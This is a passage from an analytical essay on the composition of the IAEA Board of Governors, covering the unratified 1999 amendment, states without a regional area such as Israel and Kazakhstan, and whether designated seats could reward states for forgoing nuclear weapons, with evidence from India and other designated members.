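It did so for more than twenty years. In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each area and still could not get agreement. In 1982 Spain proposed tying the number of seats to the number of IAEA members, so that the Board would grow automatically. This would have stopped the steady fall in the share of states with a seat, but developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept pressing for their own seats first. By the end of 1988, the only concrete result of eleven years of consultations was that the Board had opened its committees on technical assistance and on the budget to states without a seat. Working groups on the criteria for seats, in 1988 and again in 1995-97, failed to agree on a formula.

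### The amendment of 1999

Japan revived the negotiations with a proposal in 1998, and on 1 October 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment based on it. The Board would have 43 members, with 18 designated seats instead of 13 and 25 elected seats instead of 22.

After two decades of complaints about elected seats, the amendment made five of its eight new seats designated ones, which would raise the designated states' share of the Board from 37% to 42%. It would also do little to restore the old ratio of seats to members. The share of members with a seat on the Board fell from 33% in 1973 to 19% in 2026, and with 43 seats the 2026 share would have been 24%.

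The amendment has not entered into force. Like any change to the Statute, it needs formal acceptance by two thirds of the members. Sixty states had accepted it by 2017 and 68 by July 2025, when 120 were needed. In September 2026 the agency had 182 members, so 122 acceptances were needed. Mayhew, writing that month, found that progress had slowed further.

As membership grew, the number of acceptances required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about four every three years. Only about one state a year has accepted the amendment since 2017, so the requirement has grown slightly faster than the number of acceptances. By comparison, the 1961 amendment took sixteen months to enter into force, and the 1970 amendment took less than three years.

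Some governments no longer think the 1999 amendment is worth pursuing. Iran wants to rethink the Board's whole structure, and others consider the amendment out of date. Most states not assigned to an area would rather have the amendment enter into force than reopen a bargain that took so long to make, although most of them have not accepted it themselves.

### Israel and the list of areas

To take effect, the amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the members and also a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those present and voting. This unusual condition came mainly from a dispute about Israel.

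Israel belongs to no area, so it cannot win an elected seat. It lies in the Middle East and South Asia area, but Arab governments refused to have it in that group. In 1996 the president of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that the statement was in substance an Israeli draft resolution from the year before. Morocco defended it by pointing to the African group, which had kept South Africa out during apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards. Morocco called this "a fine example" for Israel to follow in its relations with its neighbours.

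In 1997 the Board's chair proposed assigning every state to an area "on the basis of geographic proximity", as part of a larger package. He thought any reform that left some states ineligible for the Board would contradict sovereign equality. The package failed, but Japan's proposal kept the idea of a list assigning states to areas. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members in July 1998, asked that each area have the right to decide which states joined it. Later that month it said the Arab states could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace".

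Slovenia, which chaired the Board, found the compromise in June 1999. Japan's text had allowed the General Conference to approve the list by a two-thirds majority. Slovenia raised the threshold to 90% and added that any later change to the list would need consensus within the areas it affected. These changes gave Arab governments most of the protection they wanted.

The Arab members can probably block a list by themselves. If all 35 governors vote, a 90% majority requires 32 votes, so four governors can block it. The 2025-26 Board had exactly four Arab members: Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. If all 182 members vote in the General Conference, blocking a list takes 19 votes, and the agency has about twenty Arab members.

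A list could still pass if it put Israel in a different region. A group of governments working on the problem has suggested Western Europe, the region Israel already sits with at the United Nations, but the suggestion has made no progress. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some replied that such a list would be too sensitive to exist, and others said there were several.

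Because an area group controls who is admitted to it, it can punish a state for its conduct, as the African group did with South Africa, even though Article VI contains no conduct rule. The group does not have to give reasons or set conditions for the state's return, and it can also exclude countries that nobody accuses of wrongdoing.

### Kazakhstan's way into an area

Kazakhstan was one of those countries. It joined the IAEA in 1994, is the world's largest uranium producer and gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a regional group for 30 years, which was slightly overstated because it had become independent in December 1991. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) dates the talks on joining the Far East group to 2009.

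A state without an area cannot take a turn on the Board. According to the Kazakh government, such states also cannot nominate candidates for leading positions in the General Conference, participate fully in key committees or join the regional consultations where members prepare many decisions.

From 2021 Kazakhstan presented its exclusion as a breach of sovereign equality. In August 2023 it circulated the first official list of states outside the regional groups, which named 17. Kazakhstan itself had ratified the 1999 amendment in 2019, according to *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023), an article in the Kazakh newspaper *The Astana Times*. In September 2023 the General Conference adopted Kazakhstan's resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Since the Conference cannot order a group to admit a state, the resolution only encouraged the groups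 "to exercise appropriate flexibility". It also endorsed a Group of Friends of Arealess States to work towards the list of areas.

The Group of Friends looked for ways around the regional groups' control of admission. In November 2024, under Argentina's chairmanship, it suggested that a regional group that left a state's application unanswered should give up one nomination for an elected seat. The applicant could then have that nomination once without joining the group. A separate paper proposed assigning each of the 17 states to an area and put Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe. Neither idea won enough support.

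Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan nominated itself for the Far East's elected seat, which was due to go to the Philippines under the group's arrangement. Kazakhstan belonged to no area, so its eligibility was doubtful at best, but a contested ballot would have forced the Conference to confront the question in public. Some governments feared that the dispute would dominate the meeting.

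Delegates negotiated a settlement, partly in the plenary hall. The Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan under a silence procedure, meaning they would join unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked to be considered separately from Kyrgyzstan. Mayhew suggests that it may have wanted any government that opposed it to do so specifically and fairly openly. On 19 September the Conference elected the Philippines, and on 21 November the Board heard that Kazakhstan had joined the group. The group's other members were Cambodia, China, Japan, Mongolia, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea and Vietnam.

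Kazakhstan credits the 2023 resolution with the change. The resolution may well have helped, because four other states have joined groups since then. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts to Promote the Principle of Sovereign Equality*, on the Board's March 2026 session, names them as Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal. But two years of encouragement had not gotten Kazakhstan itself into a group, and the Far East group agreed to admit it only when the alternative was a public contest for the group's seat.

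Kyrgyzstan is not among the five states admitted. Those admissions leave twelve of the original 17 states without an area: Fiji, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tajikistan, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu. Few of them have the diplomatic influence to repeat what Kazakhstan did.

Kazakhstan now has the right to compete for a seat but does not yet hold one. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the eleven states the Conference elected in September 2026, and Kazakhstan is not among them. The Far East's only reserved elected seat was not open that year because the Philippines holds it until 2027. China and Japan sit on the Board by designation, which leaves six states to share the elected seat. If they take strict turns, each will hold it for two years in every twelve. They will also have an occasional chance at the floating seat,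 for which the three Asian and Pacific areas compete.

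## Seats for restraint, and doubts about what a seat is worth

Kazakhstan's long campaign to become eligible for a Board seat suggests that it values one. Anyone who wants to use seats to reward restraint needs to know why governments value them. If they value a seat mainly as a mark of rank, a board can offer the same rank to states that forgo a dangerous technology, and would give up very little by doing so. If they value the vote, information or aid that comes with it, a seat is a practical benefit like any other, and perhaps a small one.

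### Prestige for holding back

The case for a conduct rule starts from why states want nuclear weapons. The dominant theory is that they want security. As *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) summarizes it, a state builds the bomb when conventional forces and diplomacy cannot remove a threat to its survival. The political scientist Scott Sagan proposed alternative models in 1996, and other scholars have since argued that prestige and domestic politics also matter. *Strengthening Nonproliferation* (Wilson, 2018) calls nuclear weapons "icons of national power" and warns that policies designed only around security could encourage states to acquire them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who wanted the bomb partly for prestige, according to the CIA officer who interviewed him.

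If states seek nuclear weapons partly for prestige, an institution may be able to attach that prestige to something else. Sagan thought the NPT had already begun to do this. When France tested its first bomb in 1960, it joined a club of great powers. By the early 1990s, when Ukraine had to decide whether to keep the Soviet weapons on its soil, keeping them would have put it among outcast states.

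In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, O'Neill (2006) wrote that a state has prestige when the members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power in the group. He argued that nuclear tests confer prestige better than social progress does because a test clearly succeeds or fails, everyone notices it, and it symbolises power.

Restraint has none of these advantages, since not building a bomb doesn't happen on a particular day. A designated seat could make up for part of this, because the Board makes a yes-or-no decision every year and the holder joins a body with real authority. But a seat brings little publicity, because few people outside Vienna notice who has one.

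O'Neill also pointed out that a party can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by refraining from using it. This should work best for a country like Japan, whose ability to build a bomb hardly anyone doubts. When a less advanced country refrains, others may conclude that it couldn't have succeeded anyway. The states that can gain the most prestige from restraint are therefore likely to have designated seats already because of their technology, which is a problem for a conduct rule.

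In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko drew on social psychology to describe three things a state can do when it is unhappy with its rank. It can imitate the leading states to join their clubs, compete with them directly, or seek recognition for excelling at something else. A seat for restraint would support the third option, if other governments accepted restraint as an achievement.

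Jonathan Renshon, in *Status Deficits and War* (2016), estimated states' standing from the diplomatic missions they received. He found that states with less recognition than their strength would predict were more likely to start military disputes. This finding suggests that governments will take risks over status and that a seat might appeal most to a state that feels underrated, but it doesn't show that giving such a state more recognition would make it behave better.

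These are general theories of status, and applying them to the IAEA Board extends them. Larson and Shevchenko come closest to the Board's case because they treat admission to elite clubs as a form of recognition, but they were studying the rise of China and Russia. The researchers who have estimated the value of council seats measured aid rather than status.

### When a state would accept

A state will accept a seat in return for restraint only if the bargain leaves it better off. Let S be the status that a seat brings and M its practical value in votes, information and aid. Let B be the other benefits of holding back, such as trade, technical help or a security guarantee, and let F be the value of what the state forgoes. The state accepts if

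S + M + B > F.

F includes the security and prestige that the weapon would bring, minus the cost of building it. For most countries F is low or negative, so they would refrain from building the weapon even without a reward.

Suppose B is 6 and a seat is worth 2. A state with an F of 3 refrains and a state with an F of 12 builds the weapon, with or without the seat. The seat changes the decision only if F is between 6 and 8. A seat of modest value can therefore matter, but only to governments that are already close to undecided.

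Practice seems to follow this logic. In *Who Gets What from International Organizations?*, Getmansky (2017) cites the political scientist Daniel Verdier's argument that states with little interest in nuclear weapons receive only the general benefits of the NPT, while states that give up more by complying also receive incentives from individual governments. She also cites Ariel Levite's finding that promises of civilian nuclear cooperation had helped dissuade some countries from acquiring the bomb.

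The condition above assumes that a state gets a seat only if it holds back, but many states would have one some of the time anyway. S and M therefore count only to the extent that restraint improves a state's chances of a seat. An ordinary IAEA member taking strict turns would already sit on the Board about one seventh of the time. A permanent seat in return for restraint would add about six sevenths of a seat's full value for that state, but nothing for Japan, which is always designated for its technology. Under the present rule, Japan would also have no reason to expect to lose its seat if it built a bomb.

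Status, unlike money, can affect both sides of the condition. If governments come to rank states that refrain above states that build, S rises, and F falls because the weapon brings less prestige. A cash payment would raise only the left-hand side. This is probably the best argument for using seats in particular, but it depends on a change in what governments admire, which a board cannot bring about by itself.

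The condition must also hold year after year. A hostile neighbour can raise F within months, while the value of a seat stays about the same. If the dominant theory is right about states whose survival is at risk, a board seat will not come close to offsetting F for them.

### More seats, less status

Part of a seat's value is the status it gives, which depends on how many other states have seats. If every IAEA member sat on the Board, a seat would give no status. This is a serious problem for a rule that awards seats for conduct, because many states could qualify under a loose version of it. Only eight of the agency's 182 members have nuclear weapons, so a rule that rewarded every state without them would need 174 seats.

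As a rough illustration, suppose a seat's status is proportional to the share of members without one. With 13 designated seats among 182 members, that share is 93%. It would be 50% with 91 seats and 4% with 174. The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, but status should still fall as seats are added.

The prestige of a seat depends on which states receive one as well as on how many seats there are. On O'Neill's definition, a seat brings prestige because others infer that its holder has a desirable quality. If the Board gave seats for restraint to countries that had never been able to build a bomb, others could not infer restraint from a seat, even if there were very few. Strictly limiting the seats to countries that could have built a bomb would protect their prestige, but it would also shut out most of the countries that have long complained of exclusion.

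Designated seats have become scarcer relative to the agency's membership since 1957. The agency had 60 members that year, according to figures Egypt gave the Board in 1983, reported by Mayhew. The 13 designated states made up 22% of the membership then and 7% in 2026. By the scarcity argument, a designated seat should now bring more status than it did in 1957. Egypt cited its figures as a grievance, as one would expect, because the scarcity that makes a seat more distinguished also leaves more states without one.

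There is little direct evidence that the states on the Board worry about dilution. When the Board debated adding five elected seats in February 1977, opponents talked about efficiency and balance, and none complained that a seat would mean less if more countries had one. But a government with that worry would have had good reason not to voice it.

Creating a separate class of seats for restraint would avoid crowding the existing ones, but governments might treat it as a consolation prize, like the non-voting places for Ghana and Tunisia, which some governors had called second-class. A seat for restraint would need the same vote and rights as a seat for technology, or it might imply a lower rank.

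### Threats to build

Rewarding states for restraint can give them a reason to threaten to abandon it. In the example above, the government with an F of 3 would have refrained without a reward. But because a board cannot observe F directly, that government can hint at military plans and ask for a seat as though its F were 7. Other governments may then learn that they gain less by complying quietly than by making a credible threat.

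A state could also go beyond bluffing. Since restraint requires the ability to build a weapon, a government that wants the reward might first acquire an enrichment plant it would not otherwise need. The agency's reward would then have made the world more dangerous by increasing the number of countries that could build a weapon quickly.

The best-known bargain of this sort offered energy aid rather than a seat. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years before the agreement collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Critics saw the agreement as a reward for blackmail, while its defenders pointed to the plutonium that North Korea did not produce during the freeze. Both have a point, since rewarding restraint can be worthwhile and still set a bad example.

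Status may be harder to extort than money. A reactor produces the same electricity however its owner obtained it. But if other governments know that a state got its seat by threatening to build a bomb, they are unlikely to credit it with responsibility or self-control, so the seat will bring little prestige. The vote and the information would still be valuable, so the objection still applies to them.

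The IAEA's current capability rule also gives states an incentive to approach the threshold, because it rewards advances made in a weapons programme. A conduct rule would at least end that reward once a state built the weapon.

### What a Security Council seat brings in aid

The best evidence on the material value of council seats comes from the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) examined whether developing countries received more aid during those terms, using data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001.

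Countries on the Council differ from other countries in many ways, so Kuziemko and Werker compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends in aid. They also sorted the years into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Countries plan their candidacies years ahead and cannot foresee which crises will arise during their terms, so any extra aid in newsworthy years is probably due to the seat.

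| Years on the Council | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +59% | +8%, could be chance |
| Least newsworthy third | −8%, could be chance | −10%, could be chance |
| Middle third | +54%, could be chance | −6%, could be chance |
| Most newsworthy third | about +170% | +53% |

The 59% average passes only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance. The pattern across years is more persuasive. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year and during the term, and fell back soon afterwards. A country that had simply drawn attention to its poverty would probably have kept some of the increase. Kuziemko and Werker concluded that the United States was buying influence. They estimated the average gain at $16 million a year in American aid, rising to $45 million in the most newsworthy years.

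The percentages depend heavily on how countries that received no aid are treated. The main calculation counts zero aid as one dollar, so a country that goes from no aid to a small grant shows an enormous proportional increase. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the cases without aid, the gain in the most newsworthy years shrank from 170% to about 40%, and members in the quietest years received about 40% less than usual. Aid still rose in important years, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

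Other studies have found similar favours. Getmansky cites work by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, who found that elected Council members were more likely to get loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and with fewer conditions. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), a later paper by the same three, estimated that members received about 30% fewer conditions, using up to 314 IMF arrangements from 1992 to 2008. In their book on the Council, Vreeland and Dreher called a seat a "useful commodity" for the government of a developing country.

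The gains from a seat seem to depend on how much a powerful state values the member's vote. A government that receives aid for its vote can also lose aid for voting against the donor's wishes. Yemen lost aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

### What a Board seat brings in aid

An IAEA governor has a larger share of the Board's formal voting power than an elected member has of the Security Council's. Kuziemko and Werker cite O'Neill's calculation of how often each Council member's vote would be decisive. Because of the veto, each permanent member has 19.6% of the total power and each elected member has less than 0.2%. Nobody has a veto on the IAEA Board, and the same method gives each of the 35 governors about 2.9%. But the Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, so a small share of its power may be worth far more to a donor than a larger share of the Board's.

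Getmansky's study appears to be the only statistical one of Board seats and IAEA aid. The agency gives this aid through its technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice in areas such as radiotherapy, pest control and reactor safety. Getmansky examined which countries received aid between 2004 and 2012, and how much. She also measured how much each country's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States.

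Board members did not generally receive more help than other countries. But countries far from the American position were about ten percentage points more likely to receive some help if they were on the Board. Among countries that received help, only designated members far from the American position got larger amounts. Getmansky estimated that a country as far from that position as South Africa would receive 77% more as a designated member, with a plausible range of 21% to 159%. She found no clear effect for a country with a position like Argentina's, which was somewhat closer to the American one.

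This is weaker evidence than Kuziemko and Werker's. Few designated states take much technical help, so the 77% comes from a handful of countries. Getmansky accounted for each country's aid in the previous year, but she did not compare each country on and off the Board as thoroughly as they did. She also had no data on requests. A government with an experienced mission in Vienna may submit more and better proposals, which the agency might treat no more generously than anyone else's.

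Her results for elected members need particular caution because the coding must be inconsistent somewhere. Elected members make up 22% of her observations and designated members 9%, but Board members of all kinds make up only 24%. A state cannot hold both kinds of seat at once, so the first two figures should add up to the third.

Even if the 77% is right, the money is modest. The average country received about $403,000 a year from the programme, and 77% of that is $310,000. This is about a fiftieth of the average gain in American aid for a developing country on the Security Council. It may not pay for the diplomats who do the Board's work, and the rich countries that compete for seats get no such aid. Technical help therefore probably explains little of the demand for Board seats.

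Getmansky also found a reward for conduct unrelated to seats. Countries far from the American position were about ten percentage points more likely to receive technical help once they had joined the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites and information. The United Arab Emirates, for example, received less than $100,000 a year on average before 2009. It signed the protocol that year and received $455,700.

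Countries close to the United States did not gain in this way, perhaps because many of them are rich and rarely ask for help. But the pattern also fits the threat-to-build objection, since more help went to the states whose cooperation was least certain. The agency has no formal rule linking aid to a country's record on non-proliferation, and many developing countries strongly oppose such a rule.

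### British doubts in 1977

A seat also brings work that some governments may not want. Mayhew writes that in 1977 the United Kingdom doubted that member states would want "the added burden of membership". The Board's minutes, published by the IAEA, support a narrower reading. The British governor was complaining that the African and Asian proposal contradicted itself, and said in part that allowing re-election "might imply that many countries did not particularly want to sit on the Board" and would let the same neighbours represent them.

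Nigeria had explained the day before that a region might have good reasons to keep the same country on the Board, for instance if that country had uranium. That answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether every government wanted its own seat.

Remarks by two other opponents suggest that some did not. Canada's governor said that the Board had seats for more than half of the members with permanent missions in Vienna. The Board had 34 seats, so fewer than 68 of the 109 members had missions there, and at least 42 did not. The American governor wanted elected members to "be encouraged to participate more actively", which implies that some were doing little. Both governors were arguing against more seats, so they had an interest in making demand look weak. Still, a country without a mission in Vienna would have had trouble using a seat.

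A government that was content for a neighbour to represent it cannot have cared mainly about status, since the neighbour would receive the status. It presumably cared about how its region voted. Such a government would gain little from a seat offered as a reward for restraint, and might prefer technical help.

### Separating status from material benefit

The status a seat brings is hard to value separately because it always comes with a vote, information and sometimes aid. One approach is to look at the countries that gain least from these other benefits. Rich countries do not receive development aid, yet they seek election to the Security Council. Japan served for 16 years between 1946 and 2001 and Canada for 12, according to Kuziemko and Werker's list of past members. Aid cannot be the reason, but influence or early knowledge of the great powers' plans could be.

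A few cases at the IAEA each removed one benefit of a seat. Ghana and Tunisia accepted places that carried no vote, so they must have valued something else, whether recognition, information or the chance to speak. When the Board later opened two of its committees to states without a seat, those states gained some of the information that governors had. Demand for seats continued, perhaps because of status or because states without a seat still could not vote.

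Argentina and Brazil take turns in Latin America's designated seat. The swap keeps both countries on the Board, which is enough to explain it. It therefore doesn't show that each wants its share of the more distinguished title, even though their votes count the same in a designated or an elected seat.

A better test would offer recognition alone. For example, the Board could publish a yearly list of states that could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, with no vote, documents or money attached. If governments lobbied to be on the list, that would show they valued the status. Lobbying alone would not show that status can lead to restraint, because a government may be glad to receive an honour for a decision it had already made. Evidence of that would be a state that was seriously considering a weapon and gave up the plan to get onto the list or stay on it, when neither its security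 nor the other benefits on offer had changed.

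## Whether designated seats have gone to states that held back

The IAEA has never offered recognition without a seat, but it has given out designated seats for almost seventy years, and much is known about what the holders did with their nuclear technology. If the capability rule rewarded restraint, most seats would go to states that could have built weapons but chose not to, and a state that built them would risk losing its seat. If the rule rewarded weapons, armed states would be more likely to hold seats than equally advanced unarmed ones.

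### The designated members of 1973 and 2025

The table combines the twelve designated members of 1973, as Mayhew lists them, with the thirteen of 2025-26.

| State | Armed in 1973 | In the NPT in 1973 | Armed in 2025 | In the NPT in 2025 | Weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | no | yes | no | yes, since 1973 | Explored the option until about 1971 |
| Brazil | no | no | no | yes, since 1998 | Secret programme, late 1970s to 1990 |
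| Canada | no | yes | no | yes, since 1969 | None of its own |
| China | no seat | no seat | yes | yes, since 1992 | First test 1964 |
| France | yes | no | yes | yes, since 1992 | First test 1960 |
| Germany (West Germany in 1973) | no | no | no | yes, since 1975 | Brief joint plan with France and Italy, 1957-58 |
| India | no | no | yes | no | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| Italy | no | no | no seat | no seat | Brief joint plan with France and West Germany, 1957-58 |
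| Japan | no | no | no | yes, since 1976 | None after 1945 |
| Netherlands | no seat | no seat | no | yes, since 1975 | None |
| Russia (Soviet Union in 1973) | yes | yes | yes | yes, since 1970 | First test 1949 |
| South Africa | no | no | no | yes, since 1991 | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | yes | yes, since 1968 | First test 1952 |
| United States | yes | yes | yes | yes, since 1970 | First test 1945 |

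Only five of the twelve designated members in 1973 belonged to the NPT. Three were nuclear powers, and the other two, Australia and Canada, had renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty. Australia had ratified it just that January. Of the other seven members, West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, while Brazil, France, India and South Africa had not signed.

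By 2025 twelve of the thirteen designated states were parties to the NPT. The increase came almost entirely from states joining the treaty after they had their seats, so it is little evidence that the Board had started to favour restraint. West Germany and Italy entered the designated group in 1973 and China in 1984, all while outside the NPT. China did not join until 1992. Nearly every country has now joined, so membership no longer distinguishes the designated states from others.

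Nuclear-armed states have been far more likely than others to hold a designated seat. In 1973 the IAEA had 103 members, five of them with nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Four of those five held designated seats, compared with eight of the other 98. In 2025-26, six of the eight nuclear-armed members held them, compared with seven of the roughly 170 others.

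The same laboratories, reactors and enrichment plants help a state both to build a weapon and to count as advanced in nuclear technology, so these proportions do not show that the Board rewards states for having nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but no designated seat.

### India's seat through two rounds of tests

India held a designated seat when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada, also a designated member, suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. The Board designated India again in 1975.

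The governors had some excuse for keeping India on the Board. India called the explosion peaceful, and several governments then took seriously the idea of using nuclear explosives to dig canals or release natural gas. Mayhew notes that the Board had set up a special committee on peaceful nuclear explosions around the time the NPT came into being. The guarantee of a seat for every area also protected India. If the Board had dropped India, the seat for the Middle East and South Asia would probably have gone to Pakistan, which had opened a power reactor in 1972, was also outside the treaty and had just begun a weapons programme.

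Twenty years after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the other governors chose India to chair the Board. The new chairman, Rajagopala Chidambaram, headed India's Atomic Energy Commission and had helped design the device. *Radiating confidences* (1994), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, welcomed the timing because talks on safeguards were about to start. Jasjit Singh, who directed a defence research institute in Delhi, told the magazine that having a voice on the Board was a "significant asset" because India could explain its constraints to other governments and hope to be heard.

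In May 1998 India tested again, and this time it declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. It was then a designated member of the Board, serving a term that the IAEA had announced in June 1997 and that ran until September 1998. Pakistan, which responded with its own tests later in May, was also on the Board, having won an elected seat in 1997, according to the IAEA (1997).

The Board kept India as a member in 1998. Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA General Conference* (1998) lists India on the new Board that September, and since the Conference had not elected India in 1997 or 1998, the seat must have been a designated one. The Statute requires the Board to designate members at least sixty days before the Conference, which opened on 21 September, so the governors must have chosen India by 23 July, within eleven weeks of its first nuclear test that year.

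On 25 September, the day it filled the elected seats, the General Conference adopted a resolution expressing grave concern about the tests. Rediff's *Big 5 abstain from voting on IAEA resolution* (1998), an Indian news report, gives the vote as 44 to 2, with 43 abstentions. India and Pakistan voted against, and the five recognised nuclear powers, all designated members, abstained. India was still on the Board in 1999, and the IAEA listed it among the designated members again in June 2000.

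Governments that wanted to punish India used other means, such as the economic sanctions that the United States and Japan, both designated members, imposed in 1998. The tests gained India nothing on the Board, because it had held the same kind of seat since 1957. India's record is strong evidence that the rule does not penalise a state for building weapons, but no evidence that it rewards one for doing so. China's entry in 1984, which owed much to its weapons programme, is better evidence of a reward.

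### Rank through civilian technology

The rule's defenders can still point out that most designated members had no bomb, both in 1973 (eight of twelve) and in 2025-26 (seven of thirteen). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, which can make the bomb look like a condition of high rank. On the IAEA Board, Canada, Japan, Germany and Australia sit year after year on the same terms as those five. A government that wants to be counted among the leading nuclear states can see that reactors, research and uranium may be enough.

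This argument is less convincing because several states with a seat did not lose interest in weapons. Of the eight unarmed designated members of 1973, India exploded a device within a year, South Africa went on to build six bombs, and Brazil's armed forces began a secret programme later in the decade. These three may have wanted security more than rank, or a kind of rank that a board seat could not give them.

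Australia held a designated seat from 1957, but its governments kept exploring ways to get nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s they asked Britain about buying some. A decade later Prime Minister John Gorton backed a power reactor at Jervis Bay, and he admitted long afterwards that he had wanted it partly because it could produce material for a bomb. His successor shelved the reactor in 1971, and a new Labor government ratified the NPT soon after taking office.

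A Board seat cannot have been the original reason for Canada's or West Germany's restraint, because both states committed themselves before the IAEA existed. Canada said in 1945 that it had no intention of making atomic bombs, and West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture them on its territory. Canada did value its reputation for restraint. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the United Nations in 1978 that it was the first country able to build nuclear weapons that had chosen not to. But he was claiming credit for the restraint itself, and Canada could have kept its Board seat without holding back.

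Japan's case comes closer to showing a status motive. A secret study for its government in the late 1960s found that Japan could make a bomb, but that doing so would leave it diplomatically isolated, alarm its neighbours and add little to the protection it had from the United States. Standing probably did matter, since isolation would have reduced it. But the study concerned Japan's relations with other countries in general, and a designated seat was a very small part of those.

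The best case for a direct link is the reform that brought West Germany and Italy into the designated group. An appeal from the 1968 conference of states without nuclear weapons set off the reform. The conference expressed its "assumption" that the IAEA would re-examine the Board's composition in light of its new responsibilities. The states about to accept inspections wanted more influence over the inspectors. Mayhew also records a Soviet warning in 1970 that upsetting the Board's political balance could discourage states from joining the NPT. Both sides thus assumed that seats could affect decisions about the treaty. West Germany and Italy got their seats in 1973 and ratified in 1975, which is consistent with the seats having helped persuade them to ratify.

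However, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ratified on the same day, 2 May 1975, without gaining designated seats. Belgium had even lost its share of a producer's seat in the 1973 reform. All five countries belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, and had been waiting for an agreement on how its inspections would fit with the IAEA's. That wait explains why all five ratified when they did, whereas the seats could explain the date only for West Germany and Italy. Those two may still have found the treaty easier to accept with a permanent seat on the Board.

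Spain openly sought rank on the Board for its civilian nuclear industry. Its 1982 plan would have given designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. Weapons would not have counted. In June 1987 Spain told the Board that states which had made progress in nuclear energy wanted to "play a greater role in international life", and that ignoring this wish might even be dangerous. Under Franco, Spain had studied building a bomb, and it was still outside the NPT. It joined the treaty that November, though its plan for the Board was making no progress. Its entry into the European Community the year before is a more likely reason for joining than its standing on the Board.

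No known record shows a government giving up nuclear weapons to gain or keep a designated seat. The membership lists can disprove claims about the rule, for example that a state must join the NPT to be designated or will lose its seat if it tests a nuclear device, but they cannot show why a state held back. Japan would appear on them every year whether it had refrained for the sake of the seat, for the sake of its alliance or because its public abhorred the bomb. Distinguishing these motives would require cabinet papers or negotiating records in which a government weighed the seat against the weapon.

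### States that gave up weapons or programmes

If states earned seats by renouncing nuclear weapons, those that ended a weapons programme or gave up an arsenal should have received one afterwards. The comparison below covers six such states other than South Africa and Brazil.

| State | What it gave up | Joined the NPT | Designated seat | Elected seats, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research, from 1945 to about 1970 | 1970 | 1957-58, 2020-21 | 1973, 1997 |
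| Switzerland | Weapons planning, formally ended in 1988 | 1977 | 2022-23 | 1973, 2020 |
| South Korea | Secret programme of the 1970s | 1975 | none | 2009, 2023 |
| Ukraine | Soviet warheads, removed by 1996 | 1994 | none | 2009, 2023 |
| Belarus | Soviet warheads, removed by 1996 | 1993 | none | 1999 |
| Kazakhstan | Soviet warheads, removed by 1995 | 1994 | none | none |

Sweden and Switzerland appear to have held back and received designated seats. But Sweden was first designated in 1957, as a supplier of technical assistance, while its scientists were working on a bomb. Its seat in 2020-21 came half a century after it joined the treaty. The official lists do not mark that seat as designated, but it seems to have been, because the IAEA listed Sweden on the Board for that year and Sweden had not been elected in 2020 or, according to IAEA (2019), in 2019.

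Both countries got their recent designated seats through a rotation among smaller West European states. The rotation was already under way in the late 1990s, with the Netherlands holding the seat in 1997-98, Belgium in 1998-99 and Spain in 2000-01. Sweden, Switzerland and Spain had all worked on or studied nuclear weapons and stopped. Belgium, Finland and the Netherlands never had a weapons programme, but they take turns in the same way. States that gave up a programme seem to have been neither rewarded for stopping nor penalised for having had one.

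South Korea abandoned its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure and now has about as many power reactors as India. It would have a good claim to a designated seat under a rule that rewarded either restraint or generating capacity. The Board has not given it one, perhaps because South Korea does not enrich uranium, or because China and Japan already represent the Far East. Luxembourg Forum's *Board of Governors Elects New Chair and Other Officers* (2009) and The Diplomatic Insight's *IAEA elects new members to board of governors* (2023) list South Korea among the newly elected members.

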